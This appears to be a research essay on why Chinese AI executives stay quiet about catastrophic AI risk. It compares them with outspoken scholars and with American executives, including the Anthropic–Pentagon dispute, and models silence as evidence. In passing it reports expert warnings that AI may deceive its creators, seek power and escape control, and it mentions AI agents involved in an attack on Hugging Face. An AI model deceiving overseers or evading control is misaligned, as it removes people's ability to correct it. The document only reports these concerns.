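Zhipu's signature at Seoul is somewhat more informative. No other Chinese company had signed, the sponsors were foreign governments, and the text included a promise not to develop or deploy a model if its risks could not be kept within set limits. Someone at Zhipu accepted these terms when the company could easily have waited. The reason may have been concern about the risks, a wish to win foreign customers, or both.

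Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese AI startup Stepfun, gave stronger evidence of his own views when he signed the Shanghai Consensus under his own name in July 2025. In that statement, Chinese and foreign experts warned that future AI systems "may deceive humans and escape our control". Zhu had some protection because the other signatories included the computer scientist Andrew Yao and Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs. Stepfun is not among the 22 companies known to have signed the AIIA pledge.

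## Why professors and former executives say more

Most of the Chinese experts who signed the Shanghai Consensus with Zhu Yibo in July 2025 were academics. Chinese professors and a former president of Baidu have warned publicly about extinction and loss of control since at least 2023. They live under the same Party-state as current executives, so comparing the two groups may help explain why current executives say less.

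### What the scholars have said

Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. In July 2024 he told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that people had found a way to create a species many times more powerful than themselves. Singer and colleagues quote him as adding, "Certainly, if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated." A year later he warned that large models would deceive people once the models became intelligent enough.

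Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the United Nations Security Council in July 2023 that AI posed a risk of human extinction in both the short and long term. The Global Times published his speech. According to MIRI, he said in March 2024 that a superintelligence would see humans as humans see ants.

On 29 April 2026, Zeng and Xue Lan, who leads Tsinghua's institute for international AI governance, joined a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders. Zeng said that nobody had a practical way to keep superintelligence from posing a catastrophic risk. Five months later, the heads of three Chinese companies did not answer Ro Khanna's letters. Some people in China could evidently talk to an American politician about catastrophe, although joining a panel is easier than answering a letter that contains accusations.

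Zhang Ya-Qin, the former president of Baidu, is now a professor at Tsinghua. In 2023 he compared AI to nuclear technology and said humanity might have been better off never discovering uranium and radium. Wasil and Durgin quote him alongside other Chinese experts in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024), but they searched specifically for people who acknowledged extreme risks. They describe the Chinese scholars who worry about existential risk as an influential minority.

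Two heads of state-backed laboratories take milder positions. Zhou Bowen, who once led AI work at the online retailer JD.com, directs Shanghai AI Laboratory. His "AI-45° Law" holds that safety and capability should improve at the same rate, so a graph of one against the other would rise at 45 degrees. Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed an open letter in March 2023 that called for a six-month pause on models larger than GPT-4. By mid-2025 he preferred to speed up work on defences, arguing that people should build stronger shields rather than blunt a spear because it is too sharp.

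Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI* draws mostly on speeches and articles in Chinese, many of them for entirely Chinese audiences, so such warnings are unlikely to be mainly a show for foreigners. Logogram suspects that some experts talk about safety to be counted among the world's far-sighted scientists. Looking at what experts do helps to distinguish this motive from real concern. Zhou's laboratory produces some of China's best research on dangerous capabilities, while Huang's academy has produced little safety research.

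### Who signed the joint warnings

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it. TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) counted three Chinese signatories when the statement launched. All were academics, namely Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi and Zhan Xianyuan, an assistant professor at Tsinghua. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* also lists a professor at a Beijing technical institute and the China president of HTC, a Taiwanese electronics company. No head of a leading Chinese AI developer is known to have signed.

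Company heads did sign texts from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings that Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin founded with two Western scientists in 2023. The table counts signatories from mainland China by their role at the time, using the lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. For the Venice meeting, it adds Zhang Ya-Qin, whom the safety research group FAR.AI lists in *International Dialogues on AI Safety*.

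| Meeting | Universities and research institutes | Former officials, state think tanks and safety groups | Companies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Beijing, March 2024 | 8 | 1 | 4 | 13 |
| Venice, September 2024 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | 9 | 4 | 2 | 15 |

About one in six of these signatures came from people at companies. Three of the company signatories led their companies at the time: Zhang Peng, founder and chief executive of Zhipu; Tian Tian, chief executive of the AI security company RealAI, who signed twice; and Tian Suning, chairman of the software company AsiaInfo. ByteDance's head of research, Li Hang, also signed in Beijing. Tang Jie signed in Venice as both Zhipu's chief scientist and a Tsinghua professor.

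Zhang Peng's signature on the Beijing statement is the clearest known exception to the executives' silence. He and the other signatories said that unsafe AI might pose "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". They wanted to prohibit systems that could copy or improve themselves without human control, seek power, deceive their creators, or help people build weapons of mass destruction. He signed six months before an official Chinese framework first described AI competing with humans for control. Zhipu suffered no known penalty for this signature either.

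No head of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind signed any of these four texts. These executives have other ways to publicise their views, and the organisers mainly invite scientists. Still, anyone who counted only the extinction statement would conclude that Chinese company heads never sign such warnings, although the Beijing text alone would suggest that they sign them more readily than Americans.

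The Future of Life Institute published a third statement on 22 October 2025, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Almost 65,000 people signed it. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin both signed, according to Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*. The institute also lists a "Peng Zhang" among the AI company executives but does not name his company. He may be Zhipu's chief executive, but the name is common. If he is, the head of a leading Chinese developer publicly called for a halt to one kind of AI development shortly before his company went public.

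Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed again at the fifth dialogue, held in London in 2026. The scientists expected groups with little technical skill to gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

### What protects a professor

A scholar usually has less to lose than the head of a company. A university department can teach without filing a chatbot with the CAC, and it has no share price that a professor's warnings could lower. In the earlier inequality, B > p × C, this lowers C, the harm from being punished. A former executive has much of the same protection, because his old company's regulators have less reason to treat his remarks as the company's. But he may still own shares, and some professors have ties to companies too. Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research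 in China, works at Tsinghua and is also RealAI's chief scientist.

Officials also expect scholars to advise them. Singer and colleagues describe academics as main channels for policy ideas in China. Xue Lan chaired the advisory body to the science ministry that published ethical norms in 2021, which called for AI to remain under human control at all times. When he warns about loss of control, he is developing advice he helped give officially. Zeng sits on a national committee that helps shape AI governance. These advisory roles lower p, the perceived chance of punishment, because an official is less likely to see a warning from a recognised adviser as a challenge.

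Executives do not automatically get an advisory role when they leave a company. Zhang Ya-Qin gained an accepted platform as dean of a Tsinghua institute, and Zhou gained one at a state-backed laboratory. Jack Ma had described himself as more or less retired when he criticized financial regulators in 2020, but that did not protect him. However, he still controlled Ant, and he was mocking the regulators rather than advising them.

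Foreign connections can also make outspoken scholars useful to the government. China wants influence over international AI rules, and it needs representatives whom foreign scientists will take seriously. Singer and colleagues think the government supported the China AI Safety and Development Association mainly for this reason. About 80 per cent of the students on the master's programme that Xue heads come from outside China. Zhang Ya-Qin, who was a senior adviser on the International AI Safety Report, benefits in the same way. Sitting executives may have equally good foreign contacts, but officials worry that they will reveal technical secrets, and some executives need approval to travel.

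Yao has received a public letter of praise from Xi, and Fu Ying, who signed three of the IDAIS texts, is a former vice-minister. An official would need confidence to punish someone with such powerful admirers. A former president of Baidu probably has some of this protection too. But seniority can't be essential, since Zhan was an assistant professor when he signed the extinction statement. Other assistant professors signed the IDAIS texts, perhaps reassured that famous people were signing too.

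How freely someone can speak seems to depend more on whether they have money at stake and whether they speak as an adviser than on seniority or foreign ties. Ma had fame and standing, but he had a share offering at stake and was not speaking as an adviser. Even an academic adviser's protection depends on the subject, as Lao Dongyan's banned Weibo account shows.

The Shanghai meeting of July 2025 shows more directly how much a role can matter. Wei Kai, who directs the AI institute at CAICT, signed the meeting's warning that some AI systems could already undermine their creators' attempts to control them. The meeting ended on 25 July, and the next day CAICT launched the revised industry pledge, which no longer mentioned "uncontrollable elements". Wei could sign a much plainer warning among scientists than his own organisation offered to companies. CAICT may have shortened the pledge for an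 unrelated reason, but it clearly did not regard the subject as too dangerous for its staff to discuss.

### Disagreement in Hong Kong

Not all scholars who speak about AI risk want to slow AI down. Several discussed the question in early December 2026 at the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum in Hong Kong. New essays by Dario Amodei and Sam Altman prompted the discussion. Both men said that their companies had slowed internal development in recent months, and Amodei wanted a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

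Gao Wen, the government adviser who wanted only narrow restrictions, replied that "development is paramount." The Free Press Journal, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that he did not want regulators to hold back progress over any single worry and preferred them to work on making systems trustworthy.

Gong Ke, who runs a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, said evidence and market forces should set the pace, rather than powerful people with vested interests. He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules have not stopped innovation. He said people had engineered AI and it was not an uncontrollable force of nature. He also wanted mandatory incident reporting and asked China and the United States to agree on what counts as an AI accident.

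Xue Lan, who chaired the discussion, raised a difficulty for both men when he warned that even leading developers might be unable to predict when their own models would exceed the restrictions placed on them. Gao's restrictions would work only if somebody could identify the dangerous systems in time. Aviation regulators can test an aircraft against known causes of failure, but by Xue's account AI developers may discover a dangerous ability only after they have created it.

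The speakers had political reasons to reject a slowdown, because state media had spent that autumn attacking the idea. Logogram observes that well-known Chinese experts sometimes repeat a message they have been told to promote, and generally avoid stating beliefs that conflict with Party guidelines. Where top-level policy is still unsettled, they have considerable freedom, and what they choose to say is better evidence of what they think. By this standard, Yao's 2024 warning is better evidence of his beliefs than Gao's rejection of a slowdown is of his. Gao may well have meant it, however, because he also proposed restrictions on systems that rewrite their own goals, which he didn't need to do if he only wanted to repeat the attacks on Amodei.

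### Whether the contrast shows constraint

Professors and executives may hold different private views about AI risk, since someone who thinks advanced AI could kill everyone has a reason to study safety at a university instead of selling models. Professors' worry therefore doesn't show that informed executives are also worried and that only their position keeps them from saying so. The people who organise dialogues on extreme risk also tend to invite scholars who already take it seriously, so scholars in general are less worried than the lists of signatories suggest.

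There are also far more scholars than company heads. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China has 2,000 AI scholars prominent enough for foreigners to notice and 15 heads of leading developers, and that 1 per cent of each group would warn publicly about catastrophe. About 20 scholars would speak, but there would be an 86 per cent chance that none of the executives did, even though both groups were equally willing. If the rate were 20 per cent in both groups, the chance that no executive spoke would be below 4 per cent. The contrast is therefore strong evidence of a difference between the groups only if concern is fairly common among scholars. Wasil and Durgin describe an influential minority, which suggests that it may not be.

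Professors and executives could hold different opinions because they have different expertise. Xue studies policy, and Zeng has spent years on AI ethics, so both have had reason to think about distant dangers. An executive sees how often current models fail at ordinary tasks and may find talk of superintelligence premature. Professors' warnings also do not always rest on careful arguments. Logogram's author finds some of the scholars' technical proposals vague or confused, including a 2021 paper that Huang co-wrote on the risks of artificial general intelligence.

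Commercial incentives can discourage or encourage warnings about AI risk. At Oxford in 2023 the scientists asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. A professor could sign that without paying for it, but a founder short of chips and cash would have been committing his company's money. Zhang Bo has the opposite incentive, because RealAI sells protection for AI systems. At Wuzhen in 2022 he said people had already lost control of machines whose intelligence was still rudimentary. He may have been right, but the warning also suited his company's business.

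Comparing what one person says in different roles would avoid some of these problems. Zhou Bowen says he has been thinking about artificial general intelligence since 2016, but he began speaking publicly about AI safety more recently. Leaving JD.com may have freed him to do so. It is equally possible that he became interested when others did, or that running a large research laboratory required him to take a position on the subject. Zhang Ya-Qin's known warnings also date from 2023 onwards, when concern about AI was rising around the world.

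Tang Jie was both a professor and a founder of Zhipu. In September 2024 he joined academics in Venice in calling AI safety a "global public good". In January 2026, days after Zhipu's listing, he spoke publicly about China's lag behind the United States, and that July he promised "extreme safety governance" in a message to staff. He seems to have been more willing to discuss safety with scholars and employees than with investors. However, these are only three occasions, and a founder would naturally discuss competition just after a listing.

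Even if a chief executive began to warn about AI catastrophe after leaving his company, that would not show that fear of the state had kept him quiet. He would no longer depend on the CAC and the securities regulator, but he would also no longer answer to investors, customers and a sales team. Any of these changes could explain his warnings.

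## Political pressure on AI executives in the United States compared with China

American chief executives who warn about AI can also face pressure from their government. In 2026 President Donald Trump called the warnings a hoax, and his administration tried to cut Anthropic off from all federal work and from every defence contractor. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, continued to warn about AI.

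### Trump's attack on the warnings

Trump wrote six social media posts about AI fears on 14 September 2026, according to Outlook India's *'Russia, Russia, Russia' Hoax*. Amodei had called for slower development two days earlier. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX" and said a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres pleased only China. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* quotes a passage in which he compared the alarm about AI with the Russia investigation and his two impeachments.

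That day Trump also telephoned Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, during Huang's live interview at a conference in Los Angeles. Huang put him on speakerphone, and Trump assured thousands of executives and investors that robots would not take over. In *I am the Hoax Buster*, Basu (2026) adds that David Sacks, an influential adviser to Trump on AI, has described a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials. Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the latest warnings were a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election season and to growing competition from open-source AI.

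Other politicians have accused AI executives of seeking regulatory capture, which means shaping rules to suit their own companies. The Obsolete Newsletter, a journalist's publication about the AI industry, noted in late 2024 that Senator Ted Cruz and JD Vance, now the vice-president, had made versions of this argument. On this view, executives talk about extinction to promote their products or delay regulation.

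China's Foreign Ministry gave its "fearmongering" reply on the same Monday, and Mint noted that the two governments had responded similarly. Trump told Huang that critics of AI were playing into the hands of others, possibly including China, while Chinese state media said Amodei was serving American dominance. An executive in either country who supported a slowdown that day risked being accused of helping the other country.

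### The Defense Department and Anthropic

Trump's posts did not penalise anyone, but his administration had acted against Anthropic earlier in the year. In autumn 2025, the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, had asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes what followed.

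On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to drop the restrictions on Claude. If he refused, Hegseth said, the department would label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a category Congress created for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems. Or it might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the changeover. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic.

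More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the measures. The company feared that the measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars" if they remained in force, though it gave this estimate in a lawsuit, where it had an incentive to emphasize the harm.

Lin blocked the measures 27 days after Trump announced them. On 27 August she ruled that they were unlawful retaliation for constitutionally protected speech. The government's entire written rationale was a four-page memo in which a senior official complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Two days after the date on the memo, the same official emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. Because officials were not behaving as if they feared sabotage, Lin concluded that they had wanted to make a public example of the company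 for criticising them.

The department had also labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk under a second law, and Anthropic had to challenge that designation in a different court. AEI's *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks* partly attributes the two courts' different results to this. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, did not think the law covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply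 chain risk*.

The department can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it on department work, but other federal agencies may use it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the full court to agree to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

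Amodei was arguing about surveillance and weapons, so the case is only indirect evidence of what can happen to an executive who warns of human extinction. In China, Lao Dongyan lost her Weibo account after years of criticising state surveillance. In both countries, then, the best-documented reprisals followed objections to something the state wanted to do with AI.

A company that says its technology is dangerous gives officials an argument for controlling the company, and Amodei's wider warnings did come up in the litigation. The government included his January 2026 essay on AI risk in the record it gave Lin. In November a think tank aligned with Trump urged the appeals court not to rehear the case and cited Anthropic's statements about the threats from advanced models, according to Foretek (2026), in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*.

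The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, is also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers, one of its officials confirmed to Reuters on 30 September. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The FTC therefore can't have opened it in response to the September calls for a slowdown, and there is no evidence that it singled out companies whose leaders had given warnings.

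### How the risks differ

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Who can punish | the president, departments that buy AI, regulators such as the FTC | the CAC, financial and market regulators, the state planner, security agencies, and the Party above them |
| Legal route | procurement law, the Defense Production Act, investigations | filings, listing approval, foreign investment review, exit bans, sometimes no published order |
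| Can courts reverse it? | yes, though the two courts in Anthropic's case disagreed | unlikely, because the Party stands above the courts |
| Predictability | poor, but officials may have to defend their reasons in court | poor, and officials may never give the real reason |
| Who is at risk | mainly the company; Trump threatened criminal consequences, but no prosecution is known | the company and the person, who may lose the right to travel or be detained |
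| Possible supporters | the press, members of Congress, trade groups, rivals' employees | sympathetic officials, colleagues and foreign contacts, mostly in private |

There is no publicly known case of Chinese officials punishing an AI executive for talking about the technology's dangers. In the United States, a judge has found that the government punished a company for closely related speech. This does not mean that speaking is safer in China, because few executives there have tested the limits and a reprisal could go unnoticed.

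American policy was also unpredictable. The Defense Department had given Anthropic a top secret security clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. Seven months later Hegseth accused the company of "betrayal". Trade associations told Judge Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. But the government had to hand over its four-page memo, and Anthropic could show the judge that it was inconsistent with the officials' other conduct. Jack Ma had no comparable way to find out who had stopped Ant's listing and why.

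Courts reduce the expected cost of speaking. If a court may reverse the punishment, the earlier inequality, B > p × C, becomes

B > p × [d + (1 − r) × (C − d)]

where d is the loss before the court rules and r is the chance that it then prevents the rest. Take invented values of 5 per cent for p, 100 for C, 10 for d and one half for r. The expected loss falls from 5 units without a court to 2.75 with one, so an executive who valued speaking at 4 would speak only in the country with the court. If punishment were twice as likely there, however, the expected loss would be 5.5, and the court would no longer make speaking the better choice.

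An American executive can also find allies. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities. Trade groups, civil liberties organisations, retired military officers and 149 former judges also filed briefs. *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reports that Leon Panetta, a former director of the CIA, and a group of Catholic theologians later supported a rehearing. Many Democrats want stronger AI rules, according to *‘A sick conspiracy’* (The Indian Express, 2026), although Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, warned that too many rules could make America lose its lead.

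Anthropic could rely less on rival companies for support. Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the department. Hegseth had told Amodei that the department had many other suppliers and that none of them had raised concerns like Anthropic's.

A Chinese founder in a similar dispute would have far fewer sources of help. Wang writes that since 2012 the authorities have crushed independent non-governmental organisations, imprisoned human rights lawyers and silenced labour activists. A company could still lobby officials privately, as AI developers did over the CAC's draft rules in 2023, but this works badly when the dispute is with those officials.

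### What American executives said afterwards

Amodei did not become more cautious after the government punished his company. In February he had objected to two uses of Claude. His September essay went much further, warning that AI agents might take over the internet. He published it 16 days after Lin ruled in Anthropic's favor, which may have encouraged him. But even after the appeals court ruled against Anthropic, he asked in December for a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

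Sam Altman of OpenAI had more to lose from Trump's September posts because he was on better terms with the president. They had met at a Republican convention the week before. Altman had just written that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness," and he returned to the subject in his December essay. On the day of Trump's posts, Microsoft, which had not joined the call for a slowdown, published a code of conduct saying that AI must remain subordinate to humanity.

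Anthropic addressed officials carefully. During the contract talks, Amodei told the Defense Department that he made his proposals "with tremendous respect and deference" for its expertise. But in an internal memo that later leaked, he reportedly called much of what OpenAI and the department were telling the public "straight up lies". American executives, too, can be blunter with their staff than with the government. By October, though, Anthropic was arguing in its rehearing request that the designation was retaliation for its speech about AI safety, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

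On 29 September, fifteen days after the "hoax" posts, Trump signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. NDTV Profit reported that the accord was voluntary and legally unenforceable. Amodei may have settled for less than he wanted, or Trump may have conceded that the technology needed some safeguards. Like the Chinese industry pledge, the accord is weak evidence of what any one chief executive believes, since Huang's company signed the same text as Amodei's.

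The clearest softening in American executives' language came before Trump returned to office. In 2015 Altman called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In late 2023 he said he did not think everyone would go extinct, and his September 2024 essay on the future of AI did not mention extinction. Amodei published a 14,000-word essay on AI's benefits in October 2024, partly to counter his reputation for pessimism. The Obsolete Newsletter attributes the change mainly to growing pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators, but says the two men's views may have shifted as the technology developed.

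Both men then used stronger language in 2026, although the White House was more hostile. The attack on Hugging Face had given them a new reason for alarm, and Amodei cited it. Commercial considerations and events therefore seem to have influenced their wording more than political attacks did.

Still, Amodei and Altman are the executives we would expect to keep talking. The heads of smaller companies that depend on federal contracts may have watched Anthropic's case and decided to say nothing. In a brief to Lin, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would chill professional debate about the technology's potential for "catastrophic misuse". There is no count of people who stayed silent for this reason in either country.

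### American chiefs who say little

In late 2024, The Obsolete Newsletter reviewed public statements by the heads of America's largest technology companies and found that only Elon Musk had explicitly said AI could threaten humanity's existence.

When asked about extinction in a June 2023 television interview, Tim Cook of Apple called for regulation but did not answer the question. Andy Jassy of Amazon told shareholders in April 2024 that the benefits of generative AI would "astound us all", and did not mention extinction. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving, or arriving fast.

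Huang dismissed the danger more bluntly. He told a New Yorker writer in 2023 that AI was no different from how microwaves work, and that he had never worried about it. But at a public event described in the same article, he said that no AI should be able to learn without a human in the loop. Joe Biden was president at the time, so Huang was not dismissing the danger to please Trump. Dismissing it did suit his business, since Nvidia sells chips to companies racing to build larger models. Share prices fell on the Monday after Amodei's essay, as investors considered what a slowdown would mean for chipmakers and data centres.

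According to a book cited by the newsletter, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta met Musk in 2014 and urged him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world. A chief executive can thus discourage talk of catastrophe to avoid regulation, without any pressure from the state.

These Americans run companies that resemble China's established technology groups more than its startups. Alibaba's business is much like Amazon's, and Eddie Wu's enthusiasm for superintelligence is similar to what Jassy expressed in his letter to shareholders. An American in Wu's job might well avoid discussing AI risk too, so politics may contribute to Wu's silence but isn't needed to explain it.

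The startups are harder to explain this way. The founders of DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax say they are building AGI, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, but they say less about the danger than the leaders of those two companies. Some American laboratories exist partly because their founders were already worried about AI. Altman, for example, wrote about human extinction from AI nearly a year before he co-founded OpenAI. A Chinese founder who entered the field for other reasons might have been just as quiet in California.

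### Whether warnings pay

American executives may also warn about catastrophe because doing so benefits them. A technology powerful enough to end the world sounds valuable to investors, and researchers who care about safety may prefer to work for someone who shares their concern. Strict rules can burden smaller or open-source competitors more than established laboratories. Amodei's September proposals would also have held back his Chinese competitors.

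Trump's own criticism fits poorly with this explanation. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that, "if strongly implemented", would bankrupt them. People who allege regulatory capture think instead that the rules would help the companies that request them. Both could be right if the executives expect weak enforcement or rules that mainly burden their rivals.

The Obsolete Newsletter objects that if warnings were so profitable, more of the richest technology chiefs would give them. This is only a partial answer, because a new laboratory might need to promise a world-changing invention to raise money, even though Apple doesn't. The newsletter also says that OpenAI has probably gained the most from such hype, and one reader argued that Altman used fear to win support and stopped when it became inconvenient.

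A better objection is that Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed California's SB 1047, an early attempt at binding safety rules. One might expect companies that wanted regulation to protect them from competitors to welcome the bill, unless they disliked its particular rules. The author also quotes an unnamed employee of a leading laboratory who had privately discussed the founders' motives with "basically everyone relevant" and thought their concern was usually genuine. By 2026 Anthropic had lost government work and was in a long legal fight because of its outspokenness.

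An American founder who warns about AI risk, even sincerely, can gain publicity, recruits and political allies. A Chinese founder can expect less of each, so B in the inequality is smaller for him, and he may stay quiet even if he thinks punishment is unlikely. Part of this difference is probably political too, because the Party-state has removed many of the independent groups that might have taken up his warning.

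## What silence can reveal about private belief

In either country, a founder's public statements can differ from what he believes. When social or political pressure causes the difference, the economist Timur Kuran called it preference falsification. He used the idea to explain why communist governments in Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union looked secure until shortly before they fell.

An executive who privately feared losing control of AI would be falsifying his preferences in this sense if he told an audience that AI was perfectly safe. Saying nothing about catastrophe is milder and does not count as falsification. It also leaves him free to warn people later without contradicting himself.

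Kuran's theory also explains how members of a group can hide a shared worry from one another. Suppose ten executives are all privately worried, but each will speak only after a certain number of others have. The boldest needs nobody to go first, the next needs one, the next two, and so on up to nine. The boldest speaks, then the second, and soon all ten have spoken. But if the boldest were slightly more cautious and also waited for one other person, nobody would speak, even though all ten would be just as worried and the other nine just as willing to speak.

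Zhang Peng of Zhipu signed a warning about existential risk in March 2024, but not many founders followed him. Those who didn't may have been waiting for more people to sign first, may not have been worried, or may not have known that he had signed.

### How far silence should change an observer's mind

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives a way to work out how much an executive's silence is worth as evidence:

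P(worried | silent) = (a × w) / [a × w + b × (1 − w)]

Here w is the probability the observer assigned, before considering the silence, to the executive being worried. A worried executive would stay silent with probability a, and an unconcerned one with probability b. An executive who has never thought about the subject counts as unconcerned. The strength of the evidence depends on how much larger b is than a. If they are equal, the observer learns nothing from silence.

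The figures below are invented, and in each row the observer starts with a 50 per cent probability that the executive is worried.

| Situation | Worried executives who stay silent | Unconcerned executives who stay silent | Probability that a silent executive is worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free speech | 50% | 95% | about 34% |
| Heavy constraint | 95% | 99% | about 49% |
| An official formulation makes the theme safe | 70% | 95% | about 42% |

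In a hypothetical group of 200 executives, half are worried about AI risk. If they can speak freely, and 50 of the worried and 95 of the unconcerned stay silent, then about 34 per cent of the silent executives (50 of 145) are worried. If heavy constraints raise those numbers to 95 and 99, the share is 49 per cent (95 of 194), so an executive's silence barely changes an observer's initial estimate of 50 per cent.

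Silence about a permitted theme is therefore better evidence of low concern than silence about a forbidden one. Critics of state surveillance have lost posts and accounts in China, so executives' silence about surveillance belongs in the second row. Loss of control is closer to the third row, because official documents have named it since 2024. On these figures, executives' failure to warn about loss of control is weak evidence that they are not very worried about it.

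The calculation is the same whatever keeps a worried executive quiet. If executives could speak freely but 80 per cent of the worried ones still said nothing for fear of alarming investors, a silent executive would have about a 46 per cent chance of being worried. An observer can therefore also learn little from the silence of a cautious American chief executive.

Under heavy constraint, silence also does little to settle earlier disagreements. Suppose one analyst initially puts the chance that a founder is worried at 20 per cent, and another puts it at 80 per cent. If the founder then stays silent, their estimates would fall only to about 19 and 79 per cent. More silence would help only a little. If the founder decided afresh each time whether to speak, ten silences would lower the 50 per cent in the table to about 40 per cent. But if the founder decided once to avoid the subject, ten silences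 would be no more informative than one.

The third row assumes that only 5 per cent of unconcerned executives repeat the official phrase. If 20 per cent did so to please officials, both silence and speaking would be less informative. A silent executive would have about a 47 per cent chance of being worried, and the chance that an executive who used the phrase was worried would fall from about 86 per cent to 60 per cent.

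An observer doesn't know which row applies. If free speech and heavy constraint seem equally likely beforehand, one executive's silence lowers the probability that he is worried to about 43 per cent and raises the probability of heavy constraint to about 57 per cent. His silence is therefore modest evidence both that he is not worried and that he is heavily constrained, and people who favour either explanation can cite it.

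### What list experiments have found in China

Survey researchers can measure concealed opinions without asking anyone to reveal one. In a list experiment, they randomly divide respondents into two groups. The first group sees several harmless statements, and the second sees the same statements plus a sensitive one, such as "I support the country's leader". Respondents report only how many statements they agree with. If the first group agrees with 1.6 on average and the second with 2.3, about 70 per cent of people agree with the sensitive statement, but nobody can tell which people. The researchers then compare this estimate with the share who agree when asked directly.

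*Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States* (Robinson and Tannenberg, 2018) reports four list experiments from an online survey in China. Support for the regime was 16 to 22 percentage points higher when respondents were asked directly. Other surveys have found smaller and larger gaps. In a face-to-face survey in 2012 and 2013, the gap in trust in the central government was only 4 points. In an online survey of about 1,600 people in 2018, 90.4 per cent said directly that they trusted the central government, compared with an estimated 76.7 per cent in the list experiment.

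The largest gaps came from two online surveys in June and November 2020, each with about 2,000 respondents chosen to match the census on age, gender, income and province. In June, 94 per cent said directly that they supported Xi's leadership, but the list experiment put his support between 65 and 70 per cent. Of those who said directly that they would not protest against the government, only 8 per cent gave fear as the reason. In the list experiment, nearly 40 per cent of all respondents agreed that fear kept them from protesting. Respondents who worried that the survey was being monitored may have concealed their views even in the list experiment, so true support could be lower still.

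These results show that many Chinese people hide political opinions, but they also suggest that most professed support is sincere, even on a question this sensitive. If about 67 per cent of people support Xi and 94 per cent say they do, roughly seven in ten of those who profess support mean it.

The surveys give conflicting results on whether rich people conceal their views more. Robinson and Tannenberg found the most self-censorship among wealthy, urban, female and younger respondents. In the other 2018 survey, people with high incomes overstated their trust in the government, while those with low incomes did not. This fits the idea that people with more to lose are more careful, which would apply strongly to the founder of an AI company. But the 2020 surveys found no consistent pattern by income.

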